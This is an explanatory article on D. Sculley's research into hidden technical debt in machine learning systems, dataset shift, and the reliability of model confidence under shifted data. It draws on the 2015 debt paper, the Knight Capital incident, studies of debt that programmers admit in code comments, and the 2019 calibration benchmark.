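# D. Sculley on hidden technical debt and the reliability of machine learning systems

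## Who D. Sculley is and the problem he works on

D. Sculley is a machine learning researcher who spent most of his career at Google, later ran the competition website Kaggle, and was listed as an author of an OpenAI document in August 2025. He studies the gap between how a machine learning model performs in a test and how it performs in use. A model is a program that gets its behaviour from fitting examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. It can score well in testing and then predict badly once a company uses it, or it can keep predicting well while every change to the system around it becomes slower and more expensive. Sculley has written about both problems, and his best-known paper, from 2015, applied the software engineering term "technical debt" to the second.

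### What a test score means

Much of his experience comes from predicting whether a person who sees an online advertisement will click on it. Sculley and his co-authors described this task in *Ad Click Prediction* (2013) as central to a multi-billion-dollar industry and took their case studies from a system already in use.

Each time a page is about to show an advertisement, a click predictor receives a list of signals called features: the hour, the country, the topic of the page, the colour of the banner, and how often people clicked on the advertiser's earlier ads. The company's log records the label, which is whether the person clicked. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the labels in one part of the log, the training set.

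A good fit to the training set is weak evidence that a model will predict well on new data, because a large model can overfit, learning chance details of its examples along with the patterns. Engineers therefore keep back another part of the log, the held-out test set, and score the model on it only after training. For example, the test set could contain pairs of ads that appeared on the same page, one clicked and one ignored, and the score could be the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the clicked ad the higher probability. A model that orders 9,000 of 10,000 pairs correctly scores 90%.

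Whether the 90% test score is a good estimate of next month's score depends on the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (IID). Each example is a pair (x, y) of features and a label, and IID means that every training and test pair is a separate draw from the same distribution D. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that practitioners often treat this assumption as a footnote. If future examples are also draws from D, the test score estimates the future score, and ordinary sampling statistics give the likely error. For 10,000 independent pairs and a score of 0.9, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000, or 0.003, so the true score very probably lies within about 0.6 percentage points of 90%. If future examples come from a different distribution,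 the calculation still holds for the old log but doesn't apply to the new one.

Statistical learning theory can set a limit on a model's future error without a held-out set, using the model's training error and a measure of its flexibility. Sculley and colleagues consider these limits much too loose to be useful in practice, especially for large models, which leaves testing on held-out data and the assumption behind it.

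The assumption matters so much because the predictor cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence. Suppose a shoe retailer ran a popular sale during the month of the log and advertised it with red banners. Those banners would get more clicks, so training would give red a high weight. The test set comes from the same month and has the same pattern, so that weight would raise the test score. The test cannot show that people were clicking because of the discount rather than the colour.

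In an interview recorded in August 2022, Weights & Biases' *D. Sculley — Technical Debt, Trade-offs, and Kaggle* (2022), he described this as a bargain between statisticians and machine learning researchers, and admitted that the description was a caricature. Statisticians object that correlation is not causation. Machine learning researchers answer that if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, every correlation will reappear, so the distinction can be ignored when predicting outcomes. The statisticians cannot fault this logic as long as the distributions do match. He said researchers use IID tests because the alternative is a set of much harder problems, not because they believe the world works that way.

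### When the data change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The distribution D combines how often each set of features occurs, p(x), with how likely a click is given those features, p(y|x), and either can change. When the shoe sale ends, red banners may be as common as before, but p(y|x) has changed, so the model's weight on red is now wrong.

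A change in p(x) alone can also reduce a model's overall accuracy. If the predictor orders 95% of pairs correctly in the countries that supply 90% of its traffic, and 70% in the rest, its overall score is 92.5%. If traffic then splits evenly between the two groups, the score falls to 82.5%, although the predictor is no worse in any country. In the interview, Sculley mentioned a comparable event in which a data centre in one part of the world goes down for a day, a large part of the usual input disappears, and engineers without alerts on the incoming data may not notice.

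In his most detailed example, an improvement to one team's software makes another team's model worse. One of the model's features is the topic of a text, which the other team's software supplies. That software at first handles languages other than English poorly, so training gives the unreliable topics a slight negative weight. These topics are so rare that the weight barely affects the overall score. Then the other team releases an upgrade that covers those languages far better and is an improvement by any test that team would have run. The topics now appear constantly, the old negative weight applies each time, and unless somebody retrains the model, it scores a lot of content too low.

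Sculley said he would not tell tales about his employer, and he introduced these cases with the words "you can imagine". The cases explain how a failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens or how much damage it does.

The same reasoning applies to data that isn't organized into columns. When asked in the interview about images and sound, Sculley cited a known example in which a snowy background affected how a classifier treated pictures of huskies. No engineer had defined "snow" as a feature, but the model learned the correlation from the pictures during training.

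Shift clearly occurs, but how much harm it does is less clear. In 2022 Sculley told Weights & Biases that the world "almost never" satisfies the IID assumption. Three years later he and his co-authors wrote that traditional deployed systems had often broken it "with only modest harm", and they kept their strongest language for generative models, which produce text or images. The two remarks are compatible, since shift may be constant but usually mild. If so, a broken assumption isn't enough to show that a given model will fail, and someone has to measure the harm.

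The ranking score used so far also leaves out calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If the click predictor is well calibrated, about two in a hundred of the ads it gives a 2% chance of a click get one. If all its probabilities were halved, each pair of ads would keep its order and the score would stay at 90%, but an advertiser who planned a budget around those probabilities would get twice the clicks expected. Engineers can check calibration on held-out data, but that check, like the ranking score, relies on the IID assumption. A model can be well calibrated on last month's log and overconfident on this month's traffic, when a warning of low confidence would be most useful. A benchmark that Sculley co-wrote in 2019 measured the extent of this problem.

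### Technical debt

The metaphor of technical debt, which Sculley applies to machine learning, comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who introduced it in 1992 in a report on building a financial software product. Cunningham argued that releasing code that is not yet quite right is like borrowing money. The product reaches its users sooner, and the programmers learn from seeing it in use. They repay the loan by rewriting the code to reflect what they have learned. Until they do, the interest is the extra time that every later change takes.

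Borrowing can therefore be sensible. A firm that needs to know whether anyone wants its product may be right to ship a rough version in the spring rather than a finished one in the autumn. The danger is never repaying the debt, because the interest can grow until a team spends all its effort keeping old code running. Sculley adopted both points. He said in the interview that speed is sometimes unavoidable and teams may take on the debt, but "we better be honest with ourselves about what those costs are".

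Machine learning adds kinds of technical debt that do not show up in the code. Sculley described a team in a hurry that puts every feature it can think of into a model and reaches an accuracy of 0.90. Adding twenty more features raises accuracy to 0.92, and another twenty raise it to 0.93. Accuracy has improved, but the team now has at least forty features whose individual value nobody knows, and some probably duplicate information in others. Each feature also makes the model depend on something outside it, such as users' habits or a signal that another team may change or switch off.

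Sculley's two subjects, technical debt and reliability, are connected. A feature that adds a point to a model's test score is also one more thing to maintain and one more place where the data can shift, but a test on held-out data measures only the improvement in the score.

### Career

In a short biography for a course on fabrication, Sculley wrote that he majored in art as an undergraduate, taught for several years, and started in machine learning in about 2003. His early papers, written while he was at Tufts University, dealt largely with email spam. One from 2008 examined spam filters that learn from users' mistaken reports, an early encounter with data that violate textbook assumptions.

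He joined Google in 2008 and worked on advertising for his first seven years there, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Kaggle gets a new ‘master’*. The same article says he spent twenty years at Google, which cannot be right if he started in 2008, though the figure roughly fits his whole time in machine learning. For a while he led some of the systems that predict ad clicks. He told Weights & Biases that by 2015 those systems had been running in one form or another for more than a decade, so his team had seen long-term effects that few others could yet see. That experience strengthens his testimony about technical debt, but the testimony is limited because the experience came from one very large company.

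He then moved towards research. A March 2021 talk listing, MLOps Community's *The Godfather Of MLOps*, describes him as director of engineering at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, where he led teams working on "robust, responsible, reliable and efficient" machine learning. MLOps, the work of keeping machine learning systems running, developed as a field in the years after the 2015 paper.

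Kaggle's founders, Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner, stepped down in 2022, and by August of that year Sculley was chief executive. Kaggle, which Google had bought in 2017, hosts public datasets and competitions in which thousands of teams may try to build the best model for the same problem. Sculley had run a competition there as a customer in 2011. An author biography from these years, Everand's *D. Sculley*, also lists him as general manager of third-party machine learning ecosystems at Google. The appointment looked odd to some because a competition usually rewards a single score on a fixed dataset, and he had warned against relying on that measure. Sculley said in the interview that he noticed the tension.

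Sculley had left Kaggle by May 2025. A position paper he published that month with ten co-authors gives their affiliation as Kaggle, but a footnote to his name reads "Work done at Kaggle". *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), published that August, describes two OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, and Sculley is one of its 124 authors. This is the last dated record of his position. The names are in alphabetical order without roles, so the list places him on an OpenAI project but doesn't show what his job was.

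### The papers and the evidence

The bibliography page *D. Sculley* lists at least 45 papers from 2006 to 2025, and most of those relevant here have many authors. He is first of ten on the 2015 paper about technical debt, first of eleven on the 2025 position paper, and fifth of nine on the 2019 benchmark. On a 2022 paper about models that have the same test score but behave differently in use, he is last of forty, a position that often goes to a senior researcher. He is also fourth of five on *Reliable Machine Learning* (2022), the handbook by Chen, Murphy and colleagues.

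His claims rest on three kinds of evidence. In reports from deployed systems, the basis of the 2015 paper, engineers describe what went wrong in daily operation and what made it hard to fix. In controlled experiments, such as the 2019 benchmark, researchers train models on one dataset and measure their accuracy and calibration on data they have deliberately altered. Records of stress tests and open competitions show how models behave on inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness, and how often test builders leave a way to score well without solving the problem.

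## Reports from deployed systems: hidden technical debt

Readers often treat two papers by Sculley and his Google colleagues as one. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2014) presented *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, with eight authors, at a workshop of the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). A year later, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, with ten authors, at the main conference. The two abstracts are nearly identical, but the later one adds configuration to the list of risks and makes a stronger claim. In 2014 they wrote that it is "remarkably easy" to incur massive maintenance costs, and in 2015 that they found it "common".

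Programmers usually keep maintenance manageable by dividing a program into modules with strict boundaries, so that changing one module cannot break the others. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning weakens these boundaries. Teams use machine learning when they cannot write the desired behaviour as rules, so they also cannot specify exactly what each module guarantees. Part of the behaviour comes from data, and few tools in 2015 could list a program's data dependencies the way a compiler can list its code dependencies.

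### How a better part can make a worse whole

Sculley and his co-authors call the basic problem entanglement. Suppose engineers give the click predictor a new feature that records whether an ad offers a discount. When they retrain the model, the weight on red banners falls, because the discount now accounts for those clicks, and the weights on other features change too. They call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and Sculley and his co-authors apply it to training settings and data selection as well as to features. An engineer who changes one part therefore has to test the whole model again.

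One remedy they suggest is to train separate models and combine their predictions. This suits tasks that divide naturally, but it can create entanglement of its own. Suppose a system averages two models whose errors have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation r. The variance of the averaged error is

(s1² + s2² + 2r·s1·s2) / 4.

If both variances are 1 and the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the averaged error has a variance of 0.5, half that of either model alone, because the errors partly cancel. Now one team cuts its model's variance to 0.8 by adding data that the other model already uses. The two models start to make the same mistakes, and r rises to 0.7. The variance of the averaged error is now about 0.76, so the team's 20% improvement to its own model has made the system about 50% worse. Any correlation above roughly 0.11 would have cancelled the gain. Giving the better model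 more weight barely helps, since even the best weights leave a variance of 0.74.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, measured a related effect in a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and other models use its estimates to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained the depth model towards a different objective, which reduced its error from 1.28 to 1.21. But when they retrained the car detector on the new estimates, its average precision, a detection score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new depth model was more accurate nearby but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were.

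One pedestrian detector lost more, dropping from 34.42 to 27.64. Retraining alone did not solve the problem, which the researchers traced to noisy depth estimates for distant pedestrians, whom the test did not count. When they trained the detector only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the better depth model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

These results support CACE as a warning, but not Sculley and colleagues' statement that entanglement makes it "impossible" to isolate improvements. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, corrected individual components of a system that writes captions for images. Corrections to the last component, which ranks candidate captions, improved the system by 27%, while corrections to its language model added only 3%. Some corrections failed for the reason CACE suggests; for example, even when given the right list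 of activities, the language model could still produce captions such as "A woman holding an office".

Entanglement gets worse when a team builds one model on top of another. If a company has a click predictor for computers and needs one for phones, the quickest method is to train a small second model to correct the first one's predictions. Another team may then correct the phone model for tablets. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. Because each model is trained to correct the errors of the one below, improving the bottom model can make those above it less accurate, and eventually nobody can improve any single model without harming the system. Sculley and colleagues recommend giving the original model features that distinguish the devices, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

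### Signals that other teams control

Problems can also arise when another team uses a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Suppose the click predictor writes its probabilities to a shared log, and a second team uses them to decide how much stock to order. The second team's system is then an undeclared consumer. If the first team discovers that its probabilities are twice as high as they should be and corrects them, the second team's orders may halve, and neither team will know why. Access restrictions prevent this by requiring every user of a signal to ask for it.

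The same risk applies in reverse to a model's inputs. Sculley and his co-authors call a data dependency unstable if the signal changes over time, either because it comes from a model that keeps learning or because another team owns it. The upgraded topic software that Sculley later described to Weights & Biases is an example. The remedy is to keep a frozen, versioned copy of the input and move to a new version only after testing it. However, frozen copies go out of date, and somebody has to maintain every version still in use.

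Other data dependencies add little to a model but can still break it when they change. In the 2015 paper's example, a company changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers as features to ease the transition. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old number for some older products. A year later, an engineer deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and predictions for those products go wrong. The model could have worked without the old numbers from the start if someone had removed them and retrained it.

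Some of these features arrive in hurried batches like the ones Sculley described in the interview. Others are useful at first, but a later feature makes them redundant and nobody notices. To find the useless ones, Sculley and colleagues recommend regular leave-one-feature-out tests, in which engineers retrain the model without each feature in turn and compare its accuracy. A model with forty features needs forty extra training runs. If two features carry the same information, removing just one doesn't reduce accuracy but removing both may reduce it a lot, so engineers have to repeat the test after each deletion.

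### Feedback loops

A deployed model can influence the data that will later train it, which is called a direct feedback loop. If the click predictor wrongly gives a new ad a very low probability, the website rarely shows the ad, so the log contains little data that could correct the prediction. In theory the right solution is a bandit algorithm, which tries uncertain options to learn about them, but Sculley and his coauthors warn that these algorithms may not scale to the number of choices in real systems. They suggest showing some items at random, or keeping part of the data out of the model's influence.

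In a hidden feedback loop, two systems affect each other through the outside world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If the first improves, users click differently on the reviews, and the second system learns from the changed clicks. The two systems need not belong to the same company. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of two investment firms whose trading models respond to each other's purchases, including those caused by a bug.

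### Code, configuration and Knight Capital

The code that learns or predicts is only a small part of a machine learning system. Much of the rest is what Sculley and his coauthors call glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose software packages and ties the system to their quirks. They suggest that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code, though these percentages are illustrative and do not come from a count of any system's code. They recommend putting a common interface around each package so that engineers can replace it without rewriting everything around it.

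Configuration, the settings that determine which features and data a system uses, can be longer than the program. One line might exclude a feature for three days in September because the log was wrong, and another might supply a substitute for a feature that the live service lacks. A mistake in any line can waste days of computing or break the product, yet teams often leave these files untested. Sculley and his co-authors want engineers to review configurations as carefully as code and to write each new one as a small, visible change from the last.

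Code left over from old experiments adds further risk. Engineers often test an idea by adding a branch of code to the live program, with a switch to turn it on or off. Each branch is easy to add, but ten independent switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody can test them all. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, an American trading firm that they say lost $465 million in 45 minutes "apparently because of unexpected behavior from obsolete experimental codepaths".

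Their source was a press release from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), which put the loss at more than $460 million. The SEC's full order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight's order router, the program that sent customers' orders to the market, contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code that reused the old function's switch, and a technician failed to copy that code to one of eight servers. On 1 August the eighth server received orders with the switch on, ran the old function and kept buying and selling without stopping. Knight traded more than 397 million shares while processing 212 customer orders.

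The order supports the warning about dead code but not the whole description. The SEC calls the function unused, not experimental, and does not mention machine learning in its account of the router. It also finds other causes. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and its staff did not act on 97 automated emails, sent before the market opened, that pointed to the error. While trying to fix the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers, which set off the old function there too. The case shows how costly neglected code can be in any automated system, so it is poor evidence that machine learning has a special problem.

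The Knight case is better evidence for another of the paper's recommendations, action limits, which cap what a system may do before it raises an alarm and a person steps in. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

### Monitoring a running system

Sculley and his co-authors recommend action limits because the world keeps changing after launch, and tests before launch cannot cover every change. A fixed threshold can also become wrong when a model is retrained. For example, a spam filter might block any message with a score above 0.8, but after the model is retrained on new mail, ordinary messages might score 0.85. The authors suggest that software should choose the threshold again from held-out data after each update.

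Sculley and his co-authors also recommend monitoring prediction bias, the difference between the average prediction and the average outcome. If the click predictor gives a million ad views an average probability of 2%, the company should see about 20,000 clicks. If it sees only 12,000, engineers can tell that something has changed. The check takes little work and can catch dataset shift early, but a useless model that gives every ad a 2% chance would pass whenever the overall click rate was 2%. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so the authors advise checking separate groups, such as countries, as well as the total.

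### How much the paper proves

The evidence in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) is the experience of engineers at Google. Sculley and his co-authors thank colleagues for "accumulated folk wisdom". They do not report how many systems they considered, how often each problem occurred or how many hours it took, and they do not compare machine learning systems with ordinary software of the same size and age. The paper therefore cannot establish that massive costs are "common" outside Google, or how common they were inside it.

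Sculley and his co-authors concede that technical debt provides no "strict metric" that a team could track over time. They add that a team's speed doesn't prove its debt is low, since the full effects appear only later. That may be true, but it makes the claim that debt slows teams down hard to refute, because a slow team seems to confirm it and a fast team may just not have been slowed yet. They offer questions instead of a measure, such as how quickly a new colleague can become productive and whether improving one signal makes others worse.

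Matthew McAteer, an engineer who had also worked at Google, reviewed the paper in *Nitpicking Machine Learning Technical Debt* (2020) and called it an opinion piece. His sharpest objection is that bandit algorithms, the paper's remedy for direct feedback loops, do not scale and are therefore useless in large systems, where debt builds up most. Sculley and his co-authors had acknowledged the problem of scale in 2015 and offered two simpler measures, which McAteer does not discuss. His criticism of the paper's treatment of hidden feedback loops is stronger, because the paper illustrates them without giving any way to fix them. McAteer also considers many of the paper's bad coding patterns to be ordinary software faults, but the table he cites as support, which he attributes to the paper, does not appear in it.

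*Technical Debt*, a chapter of a textbook on engineering machine learning products, makes a broader version of that last objection. It credits the 2015 paper with helping to motivate the MLOps movement, but treats the various machine learning debts as the results of skipping good engineering practice. On this view, careful teams can largely avoid them. That fits untested configurations and forgotten code well, but it fits entanglement less well, since Wu and colleagues retrained and tested every model in their system and some of the detectors still got worse.

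### A score for testing practice

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), on which Sculley was the last of five authors, was the first attempt to measure the problem. It acknowledges a complaint that the earlier work had identified problems but was "largely silent on how to address them". It lists 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. Many address a risk identified in 2015. For example, one checks whether every feature is beneficial, and another checks whether a change in a data dependency triggers a notification.

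A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point if software runs it regularly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for its model, 5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring therefore scores 1. "The ML Test Score" describes that score as a possibility of "serious holes in reliability" and a score above 5 as exceptional. The rule stops a team from making up for poor monitoring with well-tested data, but it also means that hard work in one section may not change the score.

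Sculley and his colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams, and none of the tests they asked about was in use at more than 80% of them. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand-line file that created its input features had no tests. Another had no way to notice if its worldwide service was making poor predictions in a single country. Several teams assumed that a larger team supplying their data would catch any errors in it.

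Training/serving skew occurs when a system computes a feature one way during training and another way in live use. Breck and colleagues report that this error had caused problems for many teams, yet the test for it was among the least used, partly because testing for it was difficult. They argue for building the test into shared software so that each team does not have to write its own.

Unlike the 2015 paper, these interviews provide counts, but only of the precautions teams took. "The ML Test Score" does not check whether teams with higher scores had fewer failures or spent less on maintenance. It reports only that the scores broadly agreed with other impressions of the same systems. It also gives all 28 tests equal weight, regardless of how much damage each might prevent.

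### Debt that programmers admit

Researchers outside Google have looked for traces of debt in the code itself. Programmers sometimes admit debt in comments such as "TODO: fix this properly". In *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023) compared such comments in 318 machine learning projects and 318 others. The share of comments admitting debt was about twice as high in the machine learning projects.

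Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, repeated the comparison and added software built on large language models (LLMs). They ran a trained classifier on 159 public Python projects of each kind to detect comments that admit debt.

| | LLM projects | Other machine learning | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
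| Median days before the first such comment | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Share of such comments later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Share removed, first such comment in a file | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The gap between machine learning and ordinary software had shrunk from a factor of 2 to 1.27, but the newer figure is uncertain. The researchers read 377 of the comments that the classifier had flagged in LLM projects and found that 44% did not admit debt. At that error rate, the true share in LLM projects would be about 2.2% rather than 3.95%. They did not report the same check for the other two groups, so differences of less than one percentage point might be due to classifier errors.

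The projects' ages also complicate the comparison, since the LLM projects date from after November 2022 and the machine learning projects from 2015 to 2021. In the older study, the typical machine learning file acquired its first admitted debt after 10 days. Selvanayagam and colleagues, sampling the same collection of projects years later, found that it took 441 days. They attribute the change to projects maturing and discarding early experiments. The last row of the table also casts some doubt on the idea that machine learning debt is special, because programmers in all three groups almost never removed a file's first admitted debt.

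The comments do support parts of the 2015 paper. In LLM projects, 30% of the admitted debt concerned deployment and monitoring and 24% concerned shared infrastructure, which fits the claim that much of the debt lies outside the model. The researchers also defined three new categories: workarounds for missing or faulty features in outside model software, updates that must wait for someone else's library, and postponed work on speed. The first resembles glue code, and the second extends the 2015 paper's concern about unstable data dependencies to code. Together the three make up 22.4% of the classified comments (about 32 of 143), though the researchers give 15% elsewhere in their paper.

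This method cannot test the claims about hidden debt, because programmers can only admit to problems they know about. They will rarely mention an undeclared consumer or a hidden feedback loop in their comments, so the absence of these problems from the studies is not evidence that they are rare.

None of the studies shows that a category of debt from the 2015 paper has disappeared, but some of the remedies now apply to fewer systems. Leave-one-feature-out tests require a list of separate features, which a program that sends text to another company's language model does not have. By 2017, teams working only with images or sound had already told Breck and colleagues that many of the data tests did not suit them.

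Prompts, the written instructions that a program sends to a language model, are a source of debt that Sculley and his colleagues did not foresee in 2015. Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, examined 93,142 Python files that use language models and linked 6.61% of the admitted debt to the wording and setup of prompts. They traced 54.49% to code that connects to OpenAI's services, but that share may largely reflect how many programmers use them. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026) reviews 73 sources on another gap in the 2015 paper, the debt that arises when a language model writes the code. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, apply 31 known kinds of debt, including glue code and hidden feedback loops, to AI agents that plan and use tools on their own. Their mapping suggests where to look for trouble, but they did not measure debt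 in working agents.

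## A controlled experiment: can a model's confidence be trusted when the data change?

Engineers' reports can show that dataset shift causes trouble, but not how much. An experiment can measure the harm from a given shift because the researchers control how far the test data depart from the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Sculley co-wrote the paper but did not lead the work. Yaniv Ovadia and Emily Fertig were credited as equal contributors.

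The experiment covered confidence as well as accuracy. Almost any model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar data. If its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy, the software around it can hold back doubtful predictions or send them to a person. That doesn't work when confidence stays high, because nobody can then tell the new mistakes from the correct answers.

### Two measures of confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort a model's predictions into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and give larger groups more weight:

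ECE = sum over groups of (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% of those right, a gap of 0.1. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% of those right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Then the data shift, and accuracy falls to 50% in the larger group and 40% in the smaller one, but the model's confidence stays the same. The gaps are now 0.4 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32.

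ECE catches errors that cancel out in a check of prediction bias, which compares only overall averages. But a useless model can still have an ECE of zero, such as one that always gives each class a probability of 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes.

The Brier score closes this loophole. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, counting the right class as 1 and the others as 0, so lower scores are better. If a model gives 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to horse, and the picture shows a cat, the score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If the picture shows a dog, the score is 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14. The useless ten-class model scores 0.9 every time. A model gets its best expected score by giving the true probabilities. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it does not measure calibration alone, and Ovadia and colleagues report both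 measures.

### Seven ways to estimate confidence

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes computes one number for each class. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest measure of confidence is the largest of these probabilities, which the experiment used as its baseline. Two years earlier, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues had found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade before.

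Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling as the remedy. After training, engineers divide all the class numbers by a constant T before applying softmax, and choose the T that best fits a held-out set. If a model gives two classes the numbers 2 and 0, its confidence is 88%, and setting T to 2 lowers it to 73%. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same, and the correction takes little compute. But engineers fit T to data that resemble the training data, so the method relies on the IID assumption.

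The remaining methods average many predictions. A deep ensemble is several networks (ten in this experiment) trained on the same data from different random starts. The networks should agree on a familiar picture, but if half give "cat" a probability of 95% on a strange one and half give "dog" 95%, the average is close to 50% for each.

Dropout produces varied predictions from a single network by switching off some of its units at random. Engineers normally do this only during training, but the researchers also did it at prediction time and averaged 128 runs for each photograph. Variational inference replaces each weight in the network with a probability distribution, draws many sets of weights and averages their predictions. The researchers also tried applying each method only to the network's last layer, which takes less computation.

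### How the researchers changed the data

Ovadia and colleagues trained each model on ordinary data and tested it on increasingly altered versions. They rotated and moved sideways the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. They also corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand. Applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each produced 80 altered versions of each test set.

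The advertising experiment is the closest to Sculley's earlier work. It used 37 million records from a Kaggle click-prediction competition run for the advertising company Criteo. The researchers replaced each categorical feature with a random value at a set rate. They describe this as a coarse imitation of a live service, where categories appear and disappear over time.

Some inputs had no right answer, so a good model should give them low confidence. A text classifier trained on ten internet newsgroups received posts from ten others, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 received pictures of house numbers. A model trained on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria received sequences from sixty other classes.

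### What happened to confidence

On ordinary photographs and mild corruptions, most methods had a low ECE. As the shift grew, accuracy and calibration got worse for every method, and the differences between methods widened. The table gives the ECE on altered data. A quarter of the altered test sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median |
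|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | no result | no result | 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 |

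Temperature scaling improved on plain softmax for photographs, but it helped much less when the corruption was severe. On CIFAR-10 its median ECE was close to that of ensembles, but its upper quartile was 0.180, compared with 0.110 for ensembles. On ImageNet the upper quartiles were 0.129 for temperature scaling and 0.053 for ensembles. Success on the ordinary test set is therefore little assurance that a correction will work on badly altered data.

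On the Criteo data, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. Its median Brier score was 0.391, against 0.385 for the plain softmax network and 0.366 for the ensemble. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so a model that gave every ad a 25% chance would score about 0.375. At the median, the plain network did no better than this constant guess, and the ensemble did only slightly better.

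Ensembles were not always the best method. On strongly altered MNIST digits, variational inference had by far the best Brier score, even though it was the least accurate method on the ordinary test set. But it was hard to get working on larger problems and did poorly on Criteo. Dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than ensembles on CIFAR-10, and a better Brier score on Criteo once the researchers had scrambled more than 60% of the categories. Ensembles also had no better ECE than plain softmax on Criteo.

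The main evidence for ensembles comes from tests on severely corrupted photographs and on inputs with no right answer. On the newsgroup posts, only ensembles were consistently less certain about unfamiliar groups than about familiar ones. Ensembles also did best on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, but even so, fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were right.

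Most of these shifts were artificial, so the experiment shows how models respond to a chosen amount of blur or scrambling, not how often similar shifts occur in real services. The models were also small classifiers by later standards. Training, storing and running an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times the resources of a single network, although Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

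### Are ensembles necessary?

An ensemble of ten networks is much larger than a single one, and its advantage might come from size alone. The 2019 researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters, or pattern detectors, in a single network. Under medium and severe shift, the wider network was no more accurate or better calibrated than the original.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* after comparing ensembles of four networks with more than 200 single networks. A network's performance on ordinary pictures largely predicts its performance on shifted ones. The same relationship held for ensembles, so a single network that matched an ensemble on ordinary pictures should also match it on shifted ones.

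Abe and colleagues also tested the usual explanation for why ensembles help, that the members disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. The members did disagree more on shifted pictures. But when they compared pictures on which the individual networks were equally unsure, the disagreement was nearly the same for shifted and ordinary ones. The wider network in the 2019 check may have performed worse than the ensemble on ordinary pictures, in which case the two findings are compatible.

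Sculley also co-wrote *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a larger study with 26 authors that combined bigger networks with an efficient form of ensemble. The researchers started with networks already trained on very large collections of images or text and added BatchEnsemble, in which the members share most of their weights and each has only a few of its own. They tested the resulting models on ten types of task and 40 datasets. Some tasks measured whether a model could refer cases it was likely to get wrong to a person, or learn from a few examples.

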